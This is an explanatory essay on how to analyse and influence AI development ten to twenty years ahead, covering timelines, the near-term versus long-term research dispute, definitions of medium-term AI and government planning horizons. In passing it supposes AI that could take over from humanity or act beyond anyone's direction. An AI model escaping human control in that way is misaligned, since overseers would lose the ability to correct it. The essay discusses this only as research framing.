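# Analysing and Influencing AI Development Ten to Twenty Years Ahead

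## How AI came to be discussed in near and long terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. People who study its effects on society have mostly asked about systems already in use or about a distant time when machines outthink everyone. They have paid less attention to the years between. As of December 2026, the period ten to twenty years ahead is 2036 to 2046. Many of today's laws, power plants and civil servants will still be in place then, but nobody can predict the AI of that period simply by extrapolating from current products. Analysing the period means working out what AI might be able to do by then and how people might be using it. Influencing it means finding decisions that can be made now or soon and would still make a difference then.

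### Levels of AI and timelines

Arguments about the future of AI constantly refer to two levels of AI. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI changes civilisation on a large scale, whatever its abilities. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives some markers of transformative AI: it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI can reach either level without the other. Human-level AI might change little for years if firms adopted it slowly, and a narrower system might double the speed of research.

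Human-level AI has no sharp threshold. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and plan for it, but once inside they won't agree on which step took them in. In Ord's view, AI has already reached this blurry boundary. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems deserve the name AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" therefore conveys little unless the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

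An AI timeline is a probability distribution showing how likely a person or group thinks a stated level of AI is to arrive in each year, though in casual talk the term means a single date. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval runs from the year by which they see a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which they see a 90% chance, so they see a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

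Ord's essay examines Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, considers 2028 the single likeliest year, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader who takes "2030" to mean 2029 to 2031 misses most of this range. Such forecasts typically extend much further after the median than before it, because the arrival date can't be in the past but has no upper limit. Ord's own median, for transformative AI, is 2038, which falls inside the ten-to-twenty-year window.

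In late 2026, AI systems carry out long technical tasks unaided. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in pre-release testing, the company's newest model answered two open questions about black holes, produced complete designs for three electronic devices that then worked, and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks that concern running trained models. AI systems are weaker still at judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable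 Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

### The quarrel of the 2010s

Concern about far-off AI is nearly as old as the field. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute recounts the history in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In 1965 I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they left human intelligence "far behind". Early researchers expected human-level AI soon. When it did not come, the field went through a lean period known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and talk of general intelligence became slightly embarrassing.

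Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, then began to work well. It brought AI into medicine and cars, and made the ambitious early forecasts seem less far-fetched. At about the same time, in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about how a machine far more intelligent than people might cause a catastrophe. Celebrities began to discuss the subject, funding followed, and many working AI researchers were annoyed.

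One group of researchers studied harms they could document, and wrote about privacy, bias in automated decisions, and accidents with self-driving cars and who is liable for them. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* mentions two of their cases, racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole and data breaches that followed from a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and the Royal Free Hospital in Britain. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the fear of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The other group started from the size of the possible loss. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) summarized their view that superintelligent machines might be decades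 or centuries away, but that the catastrophe would be so great that work on preventing it should start at once.

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and moved to the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark in the dispute. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle Mars and crowd it, and then the problem will be urgent, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years off. One reason he doubted that human-level AI was close was that translation software had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse, so people must be learning in some quite different way. He was worried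 about jobs instead. He repeated the Mars comparison to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), adding that hype about evil machines was covering up the more serious problem of job displacement.

The joke contains a real argument, that nobody can usefully prepare for a problem whose shape depends on technology nobody has yet imagined. But the argument is strong mostly because the problem is supposed to be hundreds of years away. If the date is 2040 instead, the comparison is with a Mars colony that is already being designed, and it would be quite reasonable to raise overcrowding with its architects.

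Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the question of when superintelligence would arrive by surveying researchers. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's American professional association, asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when we would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the figures that September in *MIT Technology Review*, with a subtitle saying that few of the people who should know think AI is a threat to humanity. His argument from the dates to the lack of a threat relied on the premise that 25 years is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

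Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Etzioni's survey had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out on balance bad or catastrophic. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date, as he said in his book. Dafoe and Russell argued that if experts may ignore anything more than 25 years away, they may also ignore the worst of climate change. As an example of a confident dismissal, they cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who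 called the extraction of energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a danger can be real even if it is more than 25 years away, and that the distance does not show early work is wasted. Their supporting examples are weaker. By 2016 scientists had been measuring global warming for decades, but nobody had been measuring superintelligence, and Rutherford's blunder is a single famous case, chosen because it fitted their argument. They also said little about what anyone should do in 2016 about a machine of unknown design, which was arguably the real disagreement. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) read the exchange as a dispute about how important and tractable such work was at the time, and treat the survey of dates as largely irrelevant. In a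 short response in November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and otherwise concluded that "time will tell".

Etzioni's limit of foresight, twenty-five years from 2016, seemed generous at the time, but it falls in 2041, in the middle of the window from 2036 to 2046. The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have also changed. Ord's Forethought essay cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who says that before ChatGPT, "short" meant ten to twenty years and "long" meant no sign of AGI within thirty. Many people who are still considered to have long timelines now say ten or twenty years.

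### Reconciliation, and the gap it left

Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and later literature kept the names. Presentists hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists hold that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Baum acknowledges that this is a generalisation and that some experts accept both claims.

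More usefully, Baum explains where each view comes from. Some futurists want to build a general intelligence, the field's oldest ambition, and accept that their work may have no practical use for years. Others reason from ethics that if all lives count equally and far more people will live in the future than are alive now, then whatever might alter the course of civilisation matters most, even if the probability is small. Baum observes that AI is almost incidental to these people, who divide their attention between it, nuclear war and global warming. Presentists tend to be engineers who like systems they can test. They remember how hype has damaged the field, and they worry about their standing. Baum quotes Nils Nilsson, a historian and pioneer of AI, on the fear that work on human-level AI would "risk losing our respectability". Baum also finds it ironic that the belief that all lives count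 equally leads one person to fight racial bias in prison sentencing and another to pass over it for the sake of people not yet born.

Baum would instead divide researchers by whether they pursue AI for its intellectual interest or for the good of society. He wants everyone in the second group, whether presentist or futurist, to work together on professional norms, on technical research that makes any AI safer, and on policy. His *Bulletin* article gives the example of engineers who may want to stop a drone that hunts terrorists from also killing civilians, and one day to stop a superintelligence built to play the stock market from attacking people. In each case the machine does harm while pursuing another goal. The example depends on the assumption that what works on the drone will also work on a machine much cleverer than its designers, which is among the main things that worried futurists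 doubt.

A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar appeal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They described two seemingly separate communities and called the perceived disconnect between them a mistake. They argued that people concerned with the long term should look at current work because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form around today's issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Those focused on the present, in turn, could use the long-term community's methods of big-picture forecasting and contingency planning. Maas and Stix (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, applied an idea from legal theory to the same theme, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties back the same practical measure while disagreeing about the deeper reasons for it.

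All of this work connects the near term with the long term. A reader could agree with Baum and with Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and cooperate across the divide, without ever asking what AI would be doing in fifteen years.

In *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) attribute the neglect of the years between the near and long terms to academic training. They were introducing the work of a summer institute in Edmonton, where some 80 researchers, professionals and students had spent three days on AI and society. They described the field's attention as bimodal, concentrated on the near term and the endpoint. In their account, disciplines comfortable with speculation, namely philosophy and often technical AI research, focus on the endpoint because superintelligence lends itself to elegant theory. Most other disciplines discourage speculation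 and want observable data, which exist only for the present and the past. The years between are too far off to observe, and firms, laws and habits make them too complicated for elegant theory, so the two tendencies together left "disturbingly empty the large middle ground".

Parson and colleagues call their own account a little glib and offer no figures for it. It also fits poorly with Baum's, which places most AI researchers among the presentists because speculation embarrasses them. Ng and Etzioni fit his account better than theirs. Their explanation works well for philosophers, and for lawyers and social scientists who work from cases and data, but computer scientists seem to have split between the near and long terms. Which of the two they chose hardly matters for explaining the gap, as long as few of them studied the period in between.

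Neglecting the period between the near and long terms weakens work on both. The Trust & Technology Initiative essay describes near-term work as bound to be somewhat reactive, since researchers take up a problem after a scandal has made it visible, and mistakes get harder to correct after the fact as AI spreads into more important parts of society. Long-term work rests on assumptions so broad that it offers little help to an official working on a procurement contract or a draft law. When the Edmonton group met in July 2019, ten to twenty years ahead meant 2029 to 2039, and 2029 is now little more than two years away.

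## What near, medium and long term measure

In writing about AI, "near-term" and "long-term" often measure something other than time, and the two terms need not measure the same thing. In 2017 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, published a guide to careers in AI policy. He described near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is "much more advanced than it is today". His long-term issues would therefore arise by next summer if AI became that advanced by then.

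Prunkl and Whittlestone, who collected definitions like this one, found similar switches in other authors. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, for instance, described near-term challenges as immediate, with "fairly clear players and parameters", and long-term concerns as "less certain". But an immediate question can be very uncertain. For example, whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier is already a question today, and the answer is still hard to find.

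In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, "near-term" and "long-term" each describe a bundle of traits that often occur together. The near-term bundle contains present or foreseeable systems and immediate effects. The long-term bundle contains large advances, distant dates, and severe, lasting effects. Such bundles hide people's reasons for choosing their work. Three researchers may all work on today's AI, one because she puts living people first, another because he thinks advanced AI is too hard to predict, and another because she thinks today's problems are as serious as any future ones. News that advanced AI was close would give the first two a reason to change subject, but the third might continue with the same work.

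### Six dimensions and four

Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) distinguishes six dimensions along which AI can be nearer or further off, and Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish four. Three dimensions appear on both lists, one of them under different names, so there are seven in total.

| What the dimension measures | Near end | Long end | Name in Baum | Name in Prunkl and Whittlestone |
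|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI exists | The next few years | The distant future | Date | None |
| When society feels the effects | At once | Much further into the future | None | Impacts |
| How hard the AI is to build | Already feasible | Most difficult to achieve | Feasibility | None |
| How sure people can be about it | Clear and well understood | Speculative | Certainty | Certainty |
| What the AI can do | Least capable | Most capable | Capability | Capabilities |
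| How large the effects are | Mildest | Most extreme | Impact | Extremity |
| How soon it needs attention | Most urgent | Least urgent | Urgency | None |

The two papers use "impact" differently. Baum uses it for the size of AI's effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call "extremity", while they use "impacts" for how far into the future the effects reach. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both papers could confuse a catastrophe next year with a minor problem in 2080. The papers also differ slightly on "certainty". Baum means how sure people are that the AI can exist at all, while Prunkl and Whittlestone mean how well people understand the issues it raises. For example, engineers can be quite certain that they can build a system but have little idea how it will affect schools.

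Baum supposes that medium-term AI will affect medium-term society more than near-term AI affects near-term society, and that long-term AI will affect long-term society more still. He acknowledges that other ways of counting give other answers. Someone who thinks that only people now alive matter morally may rank near-term AI first. An economist who discounts future harms may do the same, since at 5% a year a harm twenty years away counts for 38% as much as the same harm today. Near-term AI also gains importance if we count the effects of each period's AI on every later period too, since some of its effects will last.

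Urgency, the last of Baum's dimensions, depends on more than how soon AI will arrive, and people have used it to argue for prioritising both long-term and current AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two people worried about advanced AI said they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start anyway, because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination. On this reasoning, urgency depends on the gap between the time until the AI arrives and the time needed to prepare. If the AI is forty years off and preparation takes forty years, the work has to start today. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Baum quotes, also appealed to urgency but put current AI first, because it poses "numerous pressing challenges" in the very short term.

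Prunkl and Whittlestone treat only capabilities and impacts as matters of time. They treat certainty and extremity as motives for choosing a subject. Ng appealed to certainty in his remark about Mars, arguing that people can't work productively on what they don't yet understand. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk, appealed to extremity in 2016 when it said it was more interested in developments that would affect "more people and more deeply". The two motives conflict, because anyone who wants to study the largest effects may have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this conflict may be a central cause of the divide between the two communities. They add that much of the disagreement about advanced AI seems to be about whether large advances are possible any time soon.

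### A plane of capabilities and impacts

Setting motives aside leaves two dimensions, capabilities and impacts, which Prunkl and Whittlestone draw as the axes of a graph. The horizontal axis runs from today's AI to much more advanced AI, and the vertical axis runs from immediate effects to effects far in the future.

The bottom left holds the immediate effects of current systems, such as a self-driving car accident or a biased rating that keeps a prisoner from getting parole. The top left holds the distant effects of the same systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and what the long-run consequences will be as data-intensive applications change privacy norms. The top right holds the distant effects of advanced AI, including a possible threat to humanity's survival. The bottom right holds the immediate effects of advanced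 AI, such as a human-level system taking over the work of a country's translators within months of its release.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also place research groups on the plane. The AI Now Institute, which studies harms from current systems, sits squarely at the bottom left, and the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford spans the top from left to right. Their own work lies mostly at the top left, which they chose because other researchers had neglected it. The simple labels don't fit this work well, because a futurist may call it near-term for its focus on present technology, while a presentist may call it long-term for its focus on distant effects.

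The vertical axis has two weaknesses. First, it combines how late an effect comes with how long it lasts. If an AI system helps to draw an electoral map this year and the map stays in force for thirty years, the effect is both immediate and long-lasting, so it is hard to place. Second, an effect's position depends on when the count starts. If it starts today, the bottom right corner must stay empty until someone builds advanced AI, but if it starts when the system in question is released, that corner could be the fullest.

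This second ambiguity matters a lot for the window from 2036 to 2046. The question of what AI will be doing to society in 2040 combines two questions. The first is what the AI of 2026 will have led to by then, which belongs at the top left. The second is what new systems will do in the year they appear, which belongs on the right if those systems are much more advanced than today's. A historian of technology might be a good person to ask about the first question, but answering the second requires a view on how fast AI is improving.

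### Baum's definitions and two hard cases

Defining a medium term requires a scale on which to set its boundaries. In a 2019 paper that Baum discusses, Parson and colleagues chose impacts. They distinguish medium-term AI from near-term AI by its "greater scale of application", with corresponding changes in scope, complexity and integration. It differs from long-term AI in that people still largely control how it is developed and used. Baum finds this definition reasonable for studying governance but objects to both boundaries. AI already operates on a large scale, so the first may not separate the medium term from the near term. Long-term AI might also remain under human control, as many people who study it are trying to ensure.

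Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility. It already exists, or developers are actively building it with a clear path to completion and use, and it requires no major research breakthrough. He defines long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI lies between the two, still needing a breakthrough but falling short of human level. Whittlestone's research project on the same period, described by the Trust & Technology Initiative, is also limited to AI below human level. It studies how these "intermediate" advances might have extreme and lasting effects.

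Baum measured the near and long term on different scales. He wanted to find out whether some intermediate period could matter to both presentists and futurists, so he set each camp's border on the scale that camp uses. Presentists tend to argue from feasibility and certainty, as Ng did. Futurists argue from capability and the size of the effects, and they like to quote I. J. Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Few people on either side argued from dates, though Baum mentions Etzioni as an exception.

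Baum also considered defining long-term AI by its effects. This would include narrow systems that caused enormous unemployment, which Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had listed among long-term issues. He decided against it because words like "large" and "transformative" are vague, and AI systems at the time arguably met the definition already. Human-level intelligence must have seemed a clearer threshold in 2020, but people now argue over whether existing systems have reached it.

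Baum tests his definitions on two cases in which they don't match calendar time. The first is the B-52H, an American bomber built in the 1960s that the US Air Force plans to keep flying through the 2050s. Military computer technology can also stay in use for decades. According to a 2016 report that Baum cites, some American nuclear weapon systems still ran on eight-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Baum imagines the air force fitting the B-52H with the AI of 2020, perhaps to improve its targeting, and keeping that AI for as long as the aircraft flies. Under his definition, it would still be near-term AI in 2055.

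This works as a way of sorting technologies, though it sounds odd, because an algorithm does not become more advanced as it ages. But studying near-term AI does not necessarily mean studying the near future. The bomber's software would be in use throughout the window from 2036 to 2046, alongside systems that nobody has thought of yet.

It is unclear how much AI will last this long. Baum's example is imaginary, and he limits the point mainly to projects in which AI is one component of something larger and more durable. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot in an afternoon, but replacing part of a weapon, a power station or a medical device means retesting the whole system, so the owner may well prefer to leave a working part alone. The old AI still running in 2040 will therefore probably be inside expensive machines, where it is hard to see and change.

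Long-term AI might arrive sooner than its name suggests. Baum collected surveys in which AI researchers estimated when human-level or superhuman AI would arrive. The median estimates ranged over many decades, and some were quite early. Baum doubted that the respondents, mostly computer scientists, were experts on this question, or that anyone was. If the early estimates were right, long-term AI could arrive within 25 years, and the earliest estimates might even fall within the near term.

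Baum calls this "chronological blurring". The problem is arguably worse than that, because a single system can meet his definitions of both near-term and long-term AI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. Forethought quotes him as saying that it would need "millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars (at least)", and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His list of requirements doesn't include a breakthrough. For anyone who accepted the prediction, human-level AI was near-term because it was already under development with a clear path to completion, and long-term because it was human-level, which left nothing in between to call medium-term.

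Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. If he is right, AI could spend most of the next twenty years in Baum's medium term, which covers AI that is feasible only after further research and still short of human level. Whether there is a medium term in this sense depends on a forecast of AI progress. That forecast has to cover whether human-level AI still needs a new idea or only more chips and money, which people often leave out.

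Baum said that all his terms were relative to 2019 and 2020, and that what counts as near or long would shift as time passed. This accounts for changes in when each term begins and ends, but not for overlap between the terms. It is safer to state the date and the capability separately, as in "AI short of human level in 2040". The phrase is clumsier than "medium-term AI", but its meaning is clearer. It also allows for the likely situation ten to twenty years ahead, when software from the 2020s may be running alongside AI at or above human level.

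### Five, ten, fifteen and twenty-five years

Some authors define these periods in years, and their numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. For Prunkl and Whittlestone, studying medium-term impacts could mean asking what different sectors might look like in 5 to 10 years if current trends in AI continue. Whittlestone later extended this to 5 to 15 years in an essay for the Trust & Technology Initiative, reasoning that people can still trace such effects from present research and change them. Etzioni used 25 years as the point beyond which he thought foresight was impossible.

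Counted from 2020, both ranges end before the ten-to-twenty-year window opens in 2036. Prunkl and Whittlestone published their paper in 2020, so their medium term of 5 to 10 years meant 2025 to 2030, and December 2026 already falls inside it. The later essay cites nothing published after 2020, and counted from that year its range ends in 2035. Counted from December 2026, the shorter range runs from 2031 to 2036 and barely reaches the window, while the longer one runs to 2041 and covers half of it.

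None of the numbers comes from measuring how far ahead people have foreseen AI. Etzioni's relies on a questionnaire whose most popular answer, as AI Impacts records it, was "more than 25 years", which has no upper limit. A researcher who expected superintelligence in 2042 and one who expected it in 2500 would both have chosen it. The survey could show that most respondents expected superintelligence after 2041 but not how long after, so it gave no special reason to stop looking ahead at 2041.

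Baum remarks that what is near-term for a programmer may not be near-term for a policymaker. A programmer may regard next year's model as distant, while an official drafting a law may need two years to get it passed and several more to see it enforced. Five years can therefore be near-term for the official and long-term for the programmer, even when they are discussing the same system.

### How "short" and "long" timelines moved

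The labels for AI timelines refer to time, but their meanings have changed so much that an old "short" and a new "long" can mean the same number of years. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traced the change in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She writes that it once took strong evidence to argue that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of the century. Her example is an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the view that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

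In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing at the Open Philanthropy Project, which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Giving transformative AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within twenty years was bold enough at the time to need a long defence.

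Toner thinks the old argument over short and long timelines made sense. People with short timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems were too dangerous to build, and protecting AI companies from theft, because this work could take years or decades. People with long timelines replied that there was no sign very advanced AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years. They preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

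In 2016, people with short timelines focused on the years up to 2036, while people with long timelines saw no sign of advanced AI before 2046. Neither camp gave much attention to the decade in between. By 2025, Amodei thought genius-level AI almost certain by 2030, and many people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. That means 2035 to 2045, roughly the decade that both camps had neglected.

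This change affects the argument about preparation. In 2016, the case for starting early was that AI might be 10 to 20 years away and that preparations might take just as long. Someone who now expects human-level AI in 2040 thinks it is about as far away as alarmed people thought it was in 2016. Unless preparation has become much quicker since then, the same reasons for starting early now apply to people who see no need to hurry.

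Toner's account describes people who follow AI closely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy of the essay appeared, wanted a warning about this added. The commenter wrote that two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". The anecdote is little evidence about physics or AI, but it shows that in 2025 a "long timeline" could mean ten years to people who follow AI closely and more than a lifetime to others.

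Toner also prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI", because experts use "AGI" in such different ways that it seems precise when it isn't, whereas the vaguer phrase makes people ask "human-level at what?" The same reasoning applies to all these labels. "Short" and "long" don't prompt that kind of question, so listeners have to remember to ask it.

### The dates in official plans

Governments eventually have to define terms like "medium term" and "long term", because a plan needs an end date. That date often reflects a government's calendar more than its view of AI.

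In Britain, the Government Office for Science has worked with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry on an updated set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, meant to give all departments a shared baseline for "long-term planning". In December 2026, 2030 is closer than the start of Prunkl and Whittlestone's medium term. For an earlier UK government project, the polling company Ipsos began with 22 one-hour interviews with AI specialists in February 2024 and drew up a list of issues for the next ten years, to 2034. Both horizons look like round numbers, and neither reaches 2036.

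Chinese planners set much firmer dates. The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The second and third targets require growth of about 22% and then 20% a year. The planners seem to have mostly carried the earlier rate forward to set the 2030 target.

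The main figures in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published eight years later, instead measure how widely people use AI. New smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) are to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035, ten years out, there is no figure, only the broad aim that China will have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart society. In Baum's terms, the State Council has set dates for AI's impact but not for its capability. China could in principle meet the 90% target with agents no more capable than those of 2025, or miss it even if someone builds human-level AI that year.

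China's AI targets stop at 2035, one year short of the ten-to-twenty-year window, because a stage of the Communist Party's road map for modernising the country ends then. According to the Chinese government, the party drew up the road map in 2017. Its first stage runs from 2020 to 2035 and its second to the middle of the century, and each covers three five-year plans. The national legislature adopted the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026, and China Daily (2026) presents it as groundwork for the 2035 goal. The ten-to-twenty-year window opens at the start of the second stage. If the legislature keeps to this timetable, it will adopt the first five-year plan for that stage in about March 2036, when the period the plan covers has already begun.

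The United States had an official document that looked ten to twenty years ahead, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*. It was the seventh in a series that the council, an analytic body within American intelligence, had published every four years since 1997, with each edition looking about two decades ahead. The council timed the reports to reach policymakers early in each administration, but was free to choose how far ahead they looked. In *Global Trends*, Gregory Treverton (2021), a former chair of the council, gives the range as 5 to 20 years. He adds that secret information is hardly any help beyond a year or so, which leaves a spy agency with little advantage over a good university for later years.

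A 2025 edition with the same span would have reached about 2045, but Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, stopped it. In a fact sheet on its reorganisation, her office accused the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* listed the group among the bodies due for closure. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave *The New York Times* a different reason, saying that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Neither explanation concerns whether twenty years is too far ahead to forecast.

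The US intelligence community still publishes a yearly assessment, which Congress requires. The ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) includes AI among its technological challenges and concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". Treverton thought secrets were useful only about that far ahead. Of these two public assessments, the one that remains therefore has a focus that ends nine years before the ten-to-twenty-year window begins.

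Equipment stays in use beyond the period that any of these documents covers. The B-52H is planned to remain in service past the end of the ten-to-twenty-year window, whatever anyone expects of AI by then. That horizon depends on the life of the airframe and the cost of a replacement, and it does not shorten when a new director takes office. Something similar may happen in China. Nishanth P (2026) reports in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the armed forces' turn towards AI is tied to the plan that ends in 2030. Ships and aircraft bought under that plan could easily still be in service in 2046.

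## What distinguishes the middle period

The years between today's AI and human-level AI deserve separate study only if they differ from the years before and after. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) looked for that difference in what AI does in society and who directs it. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum looked for a period that both presentists and futurists would have reason to care about.

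### Decisions larger than anyone makes today

Parson and colleagues, all then at UCLA's law school, define the middle period by comparing what AI does with what today's decision-makers do. Near-term AI helps or replaces someone whose role already exists, such as a driver or a pharmacist, or an organisation that the law treats much like a person, such as a company or a court. They think AI is used in these roles mainly because firms can currently sell products for them, and that nothing in the technology requires it. They propose starting the medium term when AI does things of greater scale, scope or complexity than any decision an identifiable actor makes today.

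They describe, in abstract terms, three forms this could take. In the first, AI does what people already do, but on such a scale that the effects change in kind. For example, a country might have thousands of caseworkers who decide who receives disability benefits. Software that drafts their letters is near-term AI. A single system that decided every claim would do the caseworkers' job, but they would lose their discretion, and whoever adjusted one threshold in the system would affect a million people overnight.

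In the second form, AI makes it possible to control an outcome that nobody controls now because it emerges from a market, social norms or relations between states. For example, nobody sets the world price of wheat, but if one system bought wheat for most of the world's millers, its operators could choose the price, and farmers could blame them for it. Parson and colleagues list a similar possible application, in which AI coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any present company.

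The third form is action that nobody takes today, alone or together, perhaps because nobody can observe enough to try. One example would be a system that tracked every whale in an ocean and steered every ship around the whales.

All three forms make it hard to decide who is legally responsible. When AI advises a doctor, a court can start with the doctor, but when AI affects the price of wheat, there is no comparable person to start with. This is probably why Parson and colleagues expect even the meaning of governance to change in the medium term. They suggest studying decisions more than algorithms, by asking who chooses to build, train and deploy a system, what those people want, and who their rivals are. They warn against assuming that the motive is always profit. Developers also compete for scarce talent, and talented people may care about scientific interest or "technological virtuosity".

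Social media supports Baum's objection to the lower boundary, that AI already operates on a large scale. By 2019 a few ranking programs were choosing what billions of people saw each day, which no editor had ever done, so on a strict reading the medium term had begun before Parson and colleagues described it. They partly concede this when they cite the targeted political messages of 2016 as an early sign. But large scale alone does not meet their criterion. A spell-checker with a billion users is still near-term AI, because each user makes the same small decisions as before. People can use the boundary to classify individual systems, but not to date the start of the medium term.

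Parson and colleagues' medium term ends when AI becomes "self-directed or independently volitional". Baum thought human-level AI could stay under human control. If it did, Baum and Parson's group could agree on every fact about it and still classify it differently. The table sorts four cases by Parson and colleagues' criterion and then by Baum's definitions.

| Case | By scale and human control | By feasibility and capability |
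|---|---|---|
| Today's software drafts a caseworker's letters | Near-term | Near-term |
| One system, built with today's methods, decides every benefit claim in a country | Medium-term | Near-term |
| Human-level AI runs a national economy on its operators' instructions | Medium-term | Long-term |
| AI short of human level acts in ways that nobody can direct any longer | Past the medium term | Near-term or medium-term |

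The second case requires only existing technology and a government willing to buy the system, so it could exist well before 2036 whatever happens in AI research. Anyone who defined the period by capability alone would have no particular reason to look for it.

### The medium-term AI hypothesis

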